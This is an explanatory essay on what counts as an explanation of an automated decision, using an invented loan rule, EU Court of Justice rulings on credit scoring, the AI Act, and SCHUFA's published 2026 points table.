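# What counts as an explanation of an automated decision: readable rules, validation on data, and simulation of outcomes

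## Rules, test results and simulations: what each can tell about a decision

An *automated decision* is an outcome for a person or a case that a computer system produces or largely determines. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse credit, hospitals use them to rank patients, and school districts use them to rate teachers. The *affected person* is the person the system decides about. Research on explaining these decisions began in the 1970s with "expert systems", which applied rules that people had written (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020, *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*). The research revived around 2016, when neural networks (programs that set their own internal parameters from data) were spreading and the European Union adopted its data protection law, the GDPR.

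There is no single accepted definition of an explanation. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on financial supervision, collects several. The one used by US banking agencies concerns how a system turns inputs into outputs, while the OECD's concerns whether the people affected can understand how the outcome came about. An ISO/IEC technical specification, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), defines explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. Under that definition, the same system can be explainable to its engineers but not to the person it turned down.

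An organisation that has to account for an automated decision can offer the rules the system followed, evidence that its outputs are usually right, or a simulation of what it would do in other circumstances. These three differ more than one might expect, even for a system small enough to check by hand.

### A refused loan

Take an invented lender that scores each application on three conditions and approves at 70 points.

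| Condition | Points available | One applicant |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment in the past two years | 40 | None missed: 40 |
| Account older than five years | 30 | Three years old: 0 |
| At most two loan applications in the past year | 30 | Three applications: 0 |
| Total | 100 | 40: refused |

*Readable rules* are the conditions, points or formula that actually produce the decision, written so that a person can read them. Here they are the first two columns of the table and the threshold of 70. From them the applicant can see that she earned 40 points for her payments and none for the other two conditions, which left her 30 short. This is a complete account of how the output was produced, but it includes no reason to think that an old account makes a borrower safer, and no evidence that people with 40 points repay less often than people with 70.

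*Validation* measures how often a system's outputs are right on cases that its builders did not use. Suppose a lender applies its approval rule to 1,000 past loans. The rule would have approved 600 of them, of which 18 ended in default (3%), and refused 400, of which 60 did (15%). It does separate safer borrowers from riskier ones. But 340 of the 400 people it would have refused paid their loans back, and the figures don't show whether a particular refused applicant resembles the 340 or the 60.

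How often the rule is right also depends on what one counts. If every refusal counts as a prediction of default, the rule is right in 642 of 1,000 cases, while approving everybody would be right in 922. The rule makes sense only if a default costs the lender more than about 5.7 times what it earns on a repaid loan (340 divided by 60), and the accuracy figure leaves out this judgement about money. The evidence is also incomplete, because the lender knows the outcome only of loans it made, so the 1,000 cases exclude everyone it had turned away before.

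*Replication* is narrower. It means independently recalculating a system's output from the same data and method, to check that the system computed it correctly. A second clerk adds 40, 0 and 0 and gets 40. This would catch a programming fault or a slip in the sum, but not a wrong input. If one of the three applications belonged to a stranger with the same name, the second clerk would still get 40. Wrong inputs are a serious worry with larger systems. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will reoffend. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of data per person, and if typists get 1% of items wrong, more than half of all questionnaires contain at least one error.

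A *what-if simulation* reruns the system for one person with some of that person's data changed. If the applicant's loan applications are reduced from three to two, her score rises to 70 and she is approved. She can then be told that she would have got the loan with one application fewer. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form for automated decisions generally in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 was refused but would have succeeded with £45,000. Their definition holds all other variables constant, and the change should be as small as possible.

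It can be hard to tell which change is "as small as possible". Our applicant would also have reached 70 with an account more than two years older, and it is unclear whether one application is a smaller change than two years. Wachter and colleagues do not settle on a measure of distance, and they suggest that several varied counterfactuals will often help more than the single nearest one. The applicant also cannot undo an application. She can only wait until one of them is more than a year old, and by then her other data may have changed too.

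Finally, a *population simulation* runs the system on many real or invented cases to see who gains and who loses. Suppose that among both applicants under 25 and applicants over 50, 80 in 100 have missed no payment and 60 in 100 have made at most two applications. The groups differ only in the age of their accounts: 10 in 100 of the younger group have one older than five years, compared with 90 in 100 of the older group. If these three facts are independent of each other within each group, the rule approves about 51 in 100 of the younger applicants and 77 in 100 of the older ones, a gap that an applicant could not discover by studying only her own 40 points. The gap arises even though the rule does not use age and the two groups pay their bills equally well.

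### Consequences that no line states

A quick reader may also miss that a missed payment always means refusal, because a person with one can earn at most 30 + 30 = 60 points. The table has no line for this. In effect, the rule approves anyone with no missed payment who also has either an old account or few applications. The points are misleading because 40 against 30 looks like only a modest difference in weight. A rule with points of 50, 25 and 25 and a threshold of 75 would make exactly the same decisions.

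If readers can miss a veto in a three-line rule, it matters what we mean by understanding a rule. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes three ways a model (the rule or formula that turns data into an output) can be transparent.

The strictest, *simulatability*, concerns the model as a whole and is the degree to which a person can work out or predict a system's output without running it. Lipton requires that a person can take the inputs and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Hase and Bansal, who tested the property in experiments in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), require only that a person can predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. The loan rule meets both definitions. Its conditions have eight possible combinations of yes and no, and it approves three of them. With thirty such conditions there would be over a billion combinations,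 though anyone could still add up the points for one case. Lipton likewise distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed for a single output, and concludes that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) agrees that simple rules are not enough when there are very many of them.

Another sense, *decomposability*, requires each input, parameter and calculation to have a meaning that a person can grasp. The lines of the loan rule meet this requirement, but the 40 points were still misleading. Lipton gives a medical example of the same weakness. In a formula that predicts flu, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also accounts for old age, infancy or weak immunity. Someone who reads that weight on its own may get the direction of the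 effect wrong.

For Lipton, *algorithmic transparency* concerns the procedure that trained the model. One can prove that training reaches a unique solution for linear models, which add up weighted inputs much as the loan rule adds up points, but he knew of no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) instead applies the phrase to models whose mathematical path from input to output is open to scrutiny. The loan rule is transparent in this later sense, but not in Lipton's until the lender discloses whether a committee chose the 40, 30 and 30 or a program fitted them to old loans.

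### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

All of this assumes that somebody can read the rule. Many models are opaque, either because they are too complicated to follow or because their owners keep them secret. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of an opaque model's output, produced afterwards by a separate method. One common method, LIME, slightly alters a person's data many times, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple formula to them. The person is then shown the most important factors in that formula.

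Rudin objects that such accounts are not *faithful*, because they do not reflect what produced the output. If an explanatory model matched the original everywhere, there would be no need for the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it cannot tell whether her case is one of them. An explanation can also predict a fair number of outcomes and still misdescribe the rule. For example, someone who saw only the ages of our lender's applicants and their results might report that the lender turns people down for being young. Rudin thinks something similar happened with COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica fitted their own formula to its scores, found that race mattered in the formula, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a score that depends on them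 could produce the same pattern.

She recommends using models that are readable to begin with. She reports that a three-line rule using age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, and argues that complex models generally gain little accuracy when the data are a table of meaningful items, as in a credit file. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, however, accept that complex models can perform better, and would let banks use some of them under safeguards.

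Rudin's objection seems right about approximations, but it does not apply equally to every post-hoc method. A what-if simulation on the actual system involves no second model. If the lender's own program approves the applicant with two applications, the counterfactual is true of that program, however opaque its workings. But this result covers only one case, and it would not have revealed the veto or the age gap. Lipton defends post-hoc explanation as a source of useful information and notes that people explain their own choices in much the same way. He also warns that a method tuned to satisfy its audience may produce plausible falsehoods.

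### Who is asking

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue that anyone asking whether a system is interpretable should always say to whom. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, gives this idea a philosophical basis by arguing that a system is opaque only relative to a person who lacks knowledge of the elements needed to explain its output. For lending, Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, distinguish the needs of loan companies, regulators, applicants and data scientists. Much the same four groups ask for explanations wherever computers make decisions about people.

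A person affected by a decision wants to know why it was made and usually wants to do something about it. Wachter and colleagues list three aims: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change. They claim that none of these requires an account of the system's internal logic. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under the GDPR, argues instead that to contest a decision, a person must understand both how the model works and why it reached this result. The loan case suggests that what a person needs to contest a decision depends on the complaint. The applicant needs only the counterfactual to object that one of the three applications was not hers, but she needs the rule, and preferably the population simulation too, to object that the five-year condition is unfair to the young.

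The operator is the employee who enters the data and receives the output. In Zednik's account, a bank teller needs to know what kind of value each field takes and which result to pass on, but little about how the system works. An operator with any discretion may need to know more. Rudin points out that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which the judge is supposed to weigh separately, and that many judges may not know this. A loan officer who has read the three conditions knows that income is not among them.

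A supervisor, such as a banking regulator, is concerned with how the system behaves over thousands of cases. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues therefore assign regulators and validators *global* explanations, which describe a model's overall behaviour, and customers *local* ones, which describe a single output. The guidelines they review expect people who did not build the model to validate it. A court may need both kinds of explanation, because it has one person's case before it and may also have to judge the system. A supervisor or a court may want to run its own what-if simulations. Tomsett and colleagues add that the system must then still respond as it did on the day of the decision. This is hard to guarantee for a model that keeps learning.

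For a developer who wants to find faults and improve performance, the line between validation and explanation is less clear. ISO/IEC list "empirical analysis", including the study of a system's errors, among the technical approaches to explainability. Lipton, by contrast, argues that people ask for interpretations because scores computed from predictions leave out something they care about. Both views can be right. The figures of 3% and 15% alone explain very little, but a developer who went through the 340 wrongly refused borrowers and found that most had young accounts would have learned why the rule fails.

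These roles can overlap. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) cautions that sorting people by role confuses what they know with what they need. A loan officer who is refused a loan, for example, knows what an operator knows but has the questions of an applicant. People in different roles can also have conflicting interests. Once applicants learn that a third application lowers their score by 30 points, some will space their applications out without becoming more likely to repay. Lipton describes borrowers who improve their credit ratings by requesting higher credit limits while spending as before. If enough applicants do such things, the score predicts repayment less well than it did on past loans, and the lender has to validate it again.

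## The EU Court of Justice on a refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract of €10 a month because her credit standing was too low. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments, and CK wanted to know how that company had arrived at it. Her complaint eventually reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court decided what explanation a company must give someone in her position.

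Dun & Bradstreet had told CK her score and claimed to have given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. The Austrian data protection authority ordered it to disclose more. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected the rest, and lost. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not tell from what she had been given how the company had forecast her behaviour. The decision became final, but the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce it, held that the company had already done enough. The company had disclosed nothing more since the decision. CK challenged the council's refusal in the Vienna Administrative Court, which then had to decide exactly what the company should disclose.

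That court also noticed that the information CK had received, including the score, showed her to have very good credit standing, while the profiling behind the refusal had classed her as unable to pay even €10 a month. Similarly, our invented lender might refuse its applicant at 40 points and then send her a table in which her points came to 100. The table would be easy to read, and a second clerk could confirm the sum, but it would not be faithful to the decision.

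The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that CK should receive: the personal data behind each factor (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. With these, someone could replicate her score. But a company could also send a matching formula and values that it had never applied to her. The expert therefore also wanted a list of the scores that the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's.

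### When a score is itself a decision

Dun & Bradstreet had supplied only an assessment, and the phone operator had refused the contract, so it was unclear which of them owed CK an explanation. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has consented to. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If a score is not a decision, the company that calculates it can argue that these rules do not apply to it.

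SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made this argument in the CJEU's *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret (it has since published a points table for a new score). It added that its business customers make the actual decisions.

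The CJEU disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. The referring German court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost all cases. Where the lender "draws strongly" on the score like this, calculating it is already an automated decision. Under a narrower reading, the agency would have had no duty to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained a calculation it had never seen. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making*, a law firm's summary, the judges saw a risk that companies would otherwise circumvent Article 22.

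So the same score, it seems, can count as a decision for one applicant and not for another. If one bank refuses nearly everyone below a threshold and another weighs the score against an interview and a business plan, only the first bank's applicants can clearly use this ruling against the agency. This is a little awkward, since an applicant may not know how her bank treats the score.

The CJEU had suspended CK's case until the SCHUFA judgment. After that judgment, the Vienna court said its questions were still open, because it needed to know what an explanation must contain.

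### "The procedure and principles actually applied"

Lawyers had disputed for years whether the GDPR includes a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, in the preamble, but not in Article 15 or Article 22. *The explanation dialogues* reports that France and Hungary had written such a right into their national laws. In CK's case the CJEU settled the dispute in favour of "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism worked and the result it reached.

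The Court began with the word "meaningful", which varies between the official translations of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use a word for useful, the Romanian version uses one for relevant, and the Spanish and Polish versions stress importance. The English and German words can refer to information that is easy to understand or to information that has some value. The Court decided that these meanings complement each other. It took the same approach to "logic involved", for which the Czech version uses a word for procedure and the Polish version one for principles, and it included both words in its standard.

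The Court reasoned that a person has a right to this information mainly so that she can express her point of view and contest the decision, and she cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons for it. A company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in reaching the result. Under Article 12 of the GDPR, the explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

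A company fails this test if it merely sends a complex mathematical formula, which few customers could understand, or describes every step of the process in detail, which would not be concise. It also cannot argue that its system is too complicated to explain. However, the Court did not require simulatability. CK need not be able to work out her own score, and the company need not disclose its full algorithm.

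The minimum content of an explanation is somewhat uncertain. Under the English version of the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the same day, adds "and how they have been used". The press release is not binding, but its longer wording seems the better reading, since a list of data alone can hardly convey a procedure.

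The word "actually" addresses the mismatch in CK's case. The CJEU separated two possible failures. If Dun & Bradstreet merely failed to send her the profile it gave the phone operator, she has a right to that profile as part of her own data. If the two results really differed, the company must also explain the difference and how it reached the result that counted against her. Even a clear account of some other calculation is not enough. This makes faithfulness a legal requirement. The judges did not have to decide whether a company may explain an opaque model with an approximate copy, as LIME does, so a company that relies on one is taking a risk.

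### Trade secrets, and who can check the explanation

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would compromise a trade secret of the company or of someone else. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a general exclusion, because the interests must be weighed in each case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the affected person may see.

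The Austrian provision is still on the statute book, but authorities and courts may no longer apply it, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. In March 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about the ruling.

Under this arrangement, a judge with a technical expert may see the formula and a year of other people's scores, and could use them to discover that the company had explained one calculation and applied another. CK may get only the concise explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough to verify it herself, and had warned that a company could otherwise send false information. The CJEU did not expressly grant her a right to that much information, but pointed out that a separate part of Article 15 lets her check whether her personal data are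 correct. She can therefore find a wrong address without help, but she may well need an authority or a court to find out whether the company followed the procedure it describes. Few people would pursue a dispute over €10 a month for as long as CK did, with more than five years passing between the final Austrian decision in her favour and the ruling in Luxembourg.

### Four answers to the loan applicant

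Suppose the invented lender sends its applicant, who earned 40 points and needed 70, one of these four answers.

| Answer | What she reads |
|---|---|
| Formula | We approve if 40a + 30b + 30c ≥ 70. |
| Accuracy figure | On past loans, 3% of the people our rule would have approved defaulted, against 15% of those it would have refused. |
| List of factors | We considered your payment record, the age of your account and your recent loan applications. |
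| Counterfactual explanation | With two loan applications in the past year instead of three, you would have got the loan. |

The formula as written is not an adequate explanation, because she cannot tell what a, b and c are and so does not know which of her data the lender used. The CJEU objected to the mere communication of a complex formula, not to formulas in general. If the lender sent the same rule as a table of three conditions with her own points filled in, it would very probably be adequate. This works only because the rule is short. A table of 300 conditions would come close to the detailed description of every step that the Court also rejected.

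An accuracy figure is a worse explanation, since it includes neither her data nor a procedure. It would be the same whether she had scored 40 or 0. Validation matters elsewhere in the law. The guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities suggest telling a refused applicant that the lender regularly tests its scoring methods to keep them fair and effective, in addition to explaining the score. German law, as set out in the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment, permits the use of a score only if the data behind it are demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method (although the German court in that case had serious doubts about whether the provision is compatible with the GDPR). A lender may therefore need test results to show that it is allowed to use the score, but those results don't explain why the applicant's score was 40.

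The list of factors shows which data the lender used but not how it used them. The applicant might conclude that her payment record had counted against her, when it had earned full points. CK had received more than that, because Dun & Bradstreet had at least claimed that the factors had equal weight, but the Austrian court still found the explanation insufficient. The list would be better if the lender named only the factors on which the applicant lost points, which is roughly how US lenders state their reasons for a refusal.

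The last of the four, the counterfactual, is the only one that resembles something the Court proposed. For profiling like that in CK's case, the CJEU wrote, the national court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The judges offered this as one possibility among others and left the finding to the Vienna court. They were also discussing whether the information is clear, which is not quite the same as whether it is complete. The sentence in the table is clear, but it mentions only one of three factors. An applicant who reads it would not know that the age of her account played any part, so she could not object to the five-year condition. The Court also spoke of the *extent* to which a variation matters, which suggests more than the single nearest change.

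The lender can meet the whole standard in a few lines because the rule is so small. It can tell her that it considered her payments, the number of applications she had made and the age of her account. She got 40 points for her payments and none for the other two, and she needed 70. The lender would have approved her if she had made one fewer application or if her account had been more than two years older.

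### Machine-made explanations before a panel of lawyers

*The explanation dialogues* credits Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell with introducing counterfactual explanations into research on explainable AI. The CJEU did not cite them, and it did not adopt their claim that a person can do without an account of the system's internal logic, because the right to an explanation it recognized covers how the mechanism works. A counterfactual can meet part of the duty to explain. It also reveals little about the formula, so a company with trade secrets may prefer it.

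Software can generate counterfactuals automatically, but researchers have seldom tested them on people. In one survey cited in *The explanation dialogues*, only 21% of the methods had been tested in experiments with human subjects. *The explanation dialogues*, a study by computer scientists and lawyers, showed GDPR specialists several kinds of automatically generated explanation. It used an invented bank that refuses credit when a model's risk score is too high. The model, a random forest (which combines the outputs of many decision trees), was trained on real credit data from southern Germany and was right in 81.5% of the held-out test cases.

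They then generated four explanations. Two were plots from SHAP, which assigns each item of data a positive or negative contribution to the score. One plot covered the whole model and the other a single customer. DICE produced two counterfactuals, which are versions of the customer's data that would have led to approval. LORE gave a pair of rules, one for the refusal and one for a different outcome. The lawyers took the role of the bank's internal legal consultant and judged explanations meant for an ordinary customer. Each lawyer saw the general SHAP plot and two of the other three explanations for each of two refused customers. The model had correctly classed one of these customers as high-risk and had classed the other wrongly.

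The lawyers found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on legality were mixed, and the authors could not name any method that complies with the GDPR. The lawyers' views on whether an explanation was lawful depended closely on how well it would let the customer exercise her rights, which is also how the CJEU later reasoned. The lawyers' answers differed little between the correct refusal and the mistaken one. This may mean that such explanations do not help anyone recognise a mistake, but the study did not test this directly.

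The study contacted about thirty experts but obtained only nine usable questionnaires and six interviews of about half an hour each. Six people assessed DICE and four assessed LORE, far too few to rank the methods. The participants were also lawyers rather than bank customers, although if specialists struggled with these explanations, customers probably would too. The study was designed while the AI Act was still a draft, and so before the ruling in CK's case. A lawyer who knew that ruling might rate DICE more favourably, or might object that its explanations, like the one-sentence counterfactual above, leave out the rest of the factors.

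The study assumes that its invented bank gives out explanations voluntarily and that they are true to the model. This assumption deserves more attention than the sample size, because CK's dispute arose partly from information that did not match the profiling. The study is therefore evidence about whether people can use honest explanations, but not about how they would cope with dishonest or careless ones.

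### Article 86 and the consumer credit rules

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 creates a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The wording does not require the decision to be *solely* automated. Article 86 could therefore cover a case in which an official considers a score before deciding, even though such a case may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

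Article 86 of the AI Act may add little for credit decisions. Under its third paragraph, it applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers a clear and comprehensible explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision. This seems right for an ordinary loan. A phone contract like CK's may not count as a credit agreement, but she would then have the GDPR right that the CJEU explained in her case, so Article 86 would again add little. Because of the words "to the extent", Article 86 could still apply where the other right is narrower.

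### Explaining a refusal and justifying it

In Górski's example of a counterfactual explanation, a bank tells a 55-year-old man that it would have approved him if he were 50 or younger. This may be true of the bank's model, and it gives him evidence of age discrimination that he can take to court. But it doesn't explain why five years should matter to a lender, and he can't become younger. Our loan applicant is in a similar position. She knows that she was refused the loan because of a third application, but she hasn't been told why that should matter.

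Górski believes that this is a general weakness of technical explanations. Companies tell people either too little (that an AI system was involved) or too much (formulas and weights with no connection to their situation). The result is a "regulatory fiction" in which firms comply on paper and consumers learn nothing they can use. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrived at a conclusion and what supports it. A judge may reach a view by hunch but has to defend it with legal reasons. Górski argues that explainability concerns how a conclusion was reached, while consumers need to know what supports it. He proposes "justifiable AI" as the better standard, and would read the right to an explanation to include a legal justification as well as a technical account.

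The existing law gives him some support. The data protection authorities already recommend, as good practice, that companies say why they consider each category of data and why a profile is relevant to the decision. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess people on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other economic circumstances. Our invented lender would have trouble meeting this requirement, because its three conditions include neither income nor expenses. The formula, the list and the counterfactual could all be accurate and clear without alerting the applicant to this omission, but a lender that had to justify its rule could hardly avoid addressing it. The lender would also have to defend the five-year condition with default rates for old and new accounts. Validation would be the right kind of evidence for this, even though it failed as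 an explanation of her refusal.

It is less clear that the GDPR, as the CJEU interpreted it, requires any of this. The judges wrote that a person must be able to understand the "reasons" for a decision, which could mean what caused it or what supports it. They also relied on guidelines under which a company should convey the rationale behind a decision *or* the criteria it used. If the company may choose, it can state only its three criteria. Górski's broad reading would remove that choice, and a consumer would understandably want this.

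A justification is not enough to explain a decision either. A company's lawyers can defend refusing people with poor credit without looking at what its software did in a particular case. CK could have agreed with such a defence and still not known why she was refused, because the score she was given showed that her credit was very good.

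## The SCHUFA credit score: a published points table

CK went to court to find out how a credit agency had scored her, but people in Germany can now work out their main credit score by hand. SCHUFA is the country's largest credit agency, and its scores can count as automated decisions under the CJEU's 2023 ruling. Jäger (2026) reports in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, a consumer guide, that it stores data on about 68 million people and supplies some 11,000 companies, including banks, shops, phone companies and energy suppliers. Until March 2026 it kept its formula secret. The old formula had 250 criteria, according to *Neuer Schufa-Score*, an article on the news site Netzpolitik. SCHUFA used to argue that people could manipulate a fully transparent score, according to *Schufa öffnet Blackbox*, a news agency report.

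### Seven questions and a rough answer

In October 2022, while its formula was still secret, SCHUFA put a score simulator online. SCHUFA describes it as a test of seven questions, one for each of the most important factors, such as instalment loans and moving house. The user gets a rough credit rating and can then change one answer to see whether the rating moves. The Paypers' *Schufa launches score simulator for credit rating transparency* reports that more than 1,800 combinations were possible, and that users could discover, for example, that an unpaid debt that had gone to court always led to an insufficient rating. Basic Thinking's *Score-Simulator* (2022) criticized the tool as superficial.

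The simulator did not rerun the system that had scored the user, though it looks like a what-if simulation. Seven answers can't reproduce a formula with 250 criteria, so the simulator must have relied on a simpler model. It is therefore more like LIME than like the loan applicant's counterfactual, and is open to Rudin's objection to approximate explanations.

The simulated rating may have differed from the real one quite often. Particle.news' *Schufa to Launch Simpler, Transparent Credit Score With Free Digital Access*, a news aggregator's summary, gives a second-hand figure of roughly 60% for how often the simulator matched a person's real rating class. *Neuer SCHUFA-Score stuft viele Verbraucher deutlich schlechter ein*, an article that relays SCHUFA's own numbers, reports that about 62% of people have the top rating under the new score, and that at the switch 9% of people rose to a better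 class and 8% fell to a worse one. Between 53% and 70% must have had the top rating before the switch, so if the simulator's users were typical, giving everyone the top rating would have been right about as often. Even a correct starting class is weak evidence that the simulator correctly showed the effect of a house move, which was its purpose.

### Twelve criteria and a sum

On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a single score from 100 to 999 points. Berliner Morgenpost's *Schufa* explains that the new score replaces the six main scores for particular industries and the "basic score", the only one that consumers could previously look up. SCHUFA had calculated the basic score separately, so consumers saw a different number from their bank. Both are now supposed to see the same score, which SCHUFA calls the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks.

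The table below follows Jäger's list of criteria. The finer steps come from three of SCHUFA's explanations: *Age of the current address*, *Age of the oldest bank contract* and *Number of inquiries and transactions for current accounts and credit cards*. The last column shows how Lena, a fictional woman, scores.

| Criterion | Points | Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | None: 264. Settled: 100, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two | None: 264 |
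| Age of oldest bank contract | Under 3 months: 0. From 3 months: 3. One year: 12. Four years: 23. Ten years: 49. Twenty years: 69. No contract: 18 | Ten years: 49 |
| Age of oldest credit card | From 0 for a new card to 81 at 15 years | New: 0 |
| Time at current address | Under 7 months: 0. From 7 months: 6. Then yearly steps up to 63 at ten years. From 15 years: 75. From 20 years: 94 | Twelve years: 63 |
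| Age of newest credit line | Under one year: 0. Over two years, or no credit line: 36 | No credit line: 36 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | None: 117. One: 82. Two: 44. Three or more: 0 | One: 82 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | None or one: 99. Four or more: 0 | One: 99 |
| New instalment loans, past 12 months | None: 66. Three or more: 0 | None: 66 |
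| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | Up to three years, or no loan: 61. Over six years: 0 | No loan: 61 |
| Status of instalment loans | Properly repaid: 19. No loan: 9. Open or badly ended: 0 | No loan: 9 |
| Property loan | Current loan or a guarantee: 55. Neither: 0 | Neither: 0 |
| Identity check | Done: 38. Not done: 0 | Done: 38 |
| Total | 100 to 999 | 767 |

The twelve maximum values add up to 999 and the twelve minimum values to 100, so the score is just the sum of the points for each criterion. Lena loses points under two criteria, because her card is new and because the bank asked SCHUFA about her. The bank's inquiry and the contract that followed count only once if they fall within 28 days of each other.

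Her 767 points put her in the class "good", which runs from 709 to 775. The class above is "excellent", and the classes below are "acceptable" (642 to 708) and "sufficient" (100 to 641). Suppose she moves house and nothing else changes. Her 63 points for the old address become 0, her total falls to 704, and she drops to "acceptable". After seven months at the new address she gets 6 points, which by themselves would take her to 710 and back into "good". If she had taken out a mortgage to buy the new home, she would have had another 55 points and a score of 759 straight after the move.

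This calculation uses the rule that produces the score, unlike the 2022 simulator. Lena can do it without SCHUFA's help, in twelve look-ups and one addition, which meets even Lipton's strict version of simulatability. Before the switch, few people could have predicted what raised or lowered the score. In Verivox's *Umfrage* (2026), a survey for a price-comparison site, 1,002 adults judged whether ten statements about the SCHUFA score were true. They made 5.6 mistakes on average, compared with about five expected from random guessing. Three quarters did not know that moving house lowers the score, and about as many did not know that a current property loan raises it. The table now lists both of these factors.

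Other consequences are harder to see. SCHUFA gives no score, rather than a lower one, to a person with an open default, such as an undisputed bill still unpaid after two written reminders. mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* says about 8% of people in Germany are in this position. Everyone who does have a score therefore gets at least 100 points for the first criterion, so it can change a score by 164 points, not 264. Someone who has settled a default regains 35 points after the first year, 17 after the second and 112 after the third, when SCHUFA must delete the record. The risk is unlikely to fall so abruptly on the day of deletion.

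Oddly, a person can also lose points by opening a first bank account. Someone without any bank contract gets 18 points, loses them all when she opens an account with an overdraft, and still has only 12 after a year. SCHUFA's reason is that someone with no account cannot overdraw one.

### What people complained about

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), published in June by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, examines how people experienced the switch. It analyses detailed reports that advisers at regional consumer centres wrote between March and May about especially striking cases. vzbv gives no total for these cases and warns that they don't show how common the problems are. In 2024, before the new score, it received 317 reports of problems with credit ratings, 79% of them about SCHUFA. The best figure for the switch itself is SCHUFA's own 8%, the share of people who fell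 to a worse class although their data had not changed. If that share holds for everyone on file, it amounts to more than five million people.

The federation groups the complaints under headings such as worse scores and contradictory criteria. Asking what would have satisfied each person is more useful for understanding what counts as an explanation.

Some wanted to understand their scores. One man's rating fell from "excellent" to "acceptable" and he could not find out which factors were responsible or how to improve it. Another sent SCHUFA specific questions and received a general account of the procedure. A third said his score had risen under the old system and crashed a day later under the new one. The table should help the first man see how to improve his rating, since he can look up the lines on which he lacks points. It can't tell him why his rating fell, because he would have to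 compare his new points with what the same facts had earned him under the old formula, which SCHUFA has not published. Many of these people were asking about the difference between two scores, which readable rules for only one of them can't explain.

Others understood the score well enough to object to it. "What does my home have to do with my finances?" asked one consumer in Hesse. A man in Bavaria who regularly compared prices was annoyed to lose points for changing providers. A 22-year-old in Saxony complained that SCHUFA treated circumstances normal for his age, such as short contracts and a short time at his address, as signs of risk. A man with no debts and more than €300,000 readily available had a score of 695, which is only "acceptable". Recalculating his score will not help him, because neither savings nor income is among the twelve criteria. He wants a justification. The published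 rules seem to have sharpened this group's complaints rather than reduced them.

On the young man's complaint, Jäger reports SCHUFA's assurance that age is not a criterion and that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a good or excellent score. The share in the whole population is about 82%. The three criteria that reward long contracts and a long time at one address are together worth up to 244 points, so we would expect some gap, as with the invented lender that never asked for an applicant's age. Whether the gap is unfair depends on whether young people with short histories default more often, which the table does not show.

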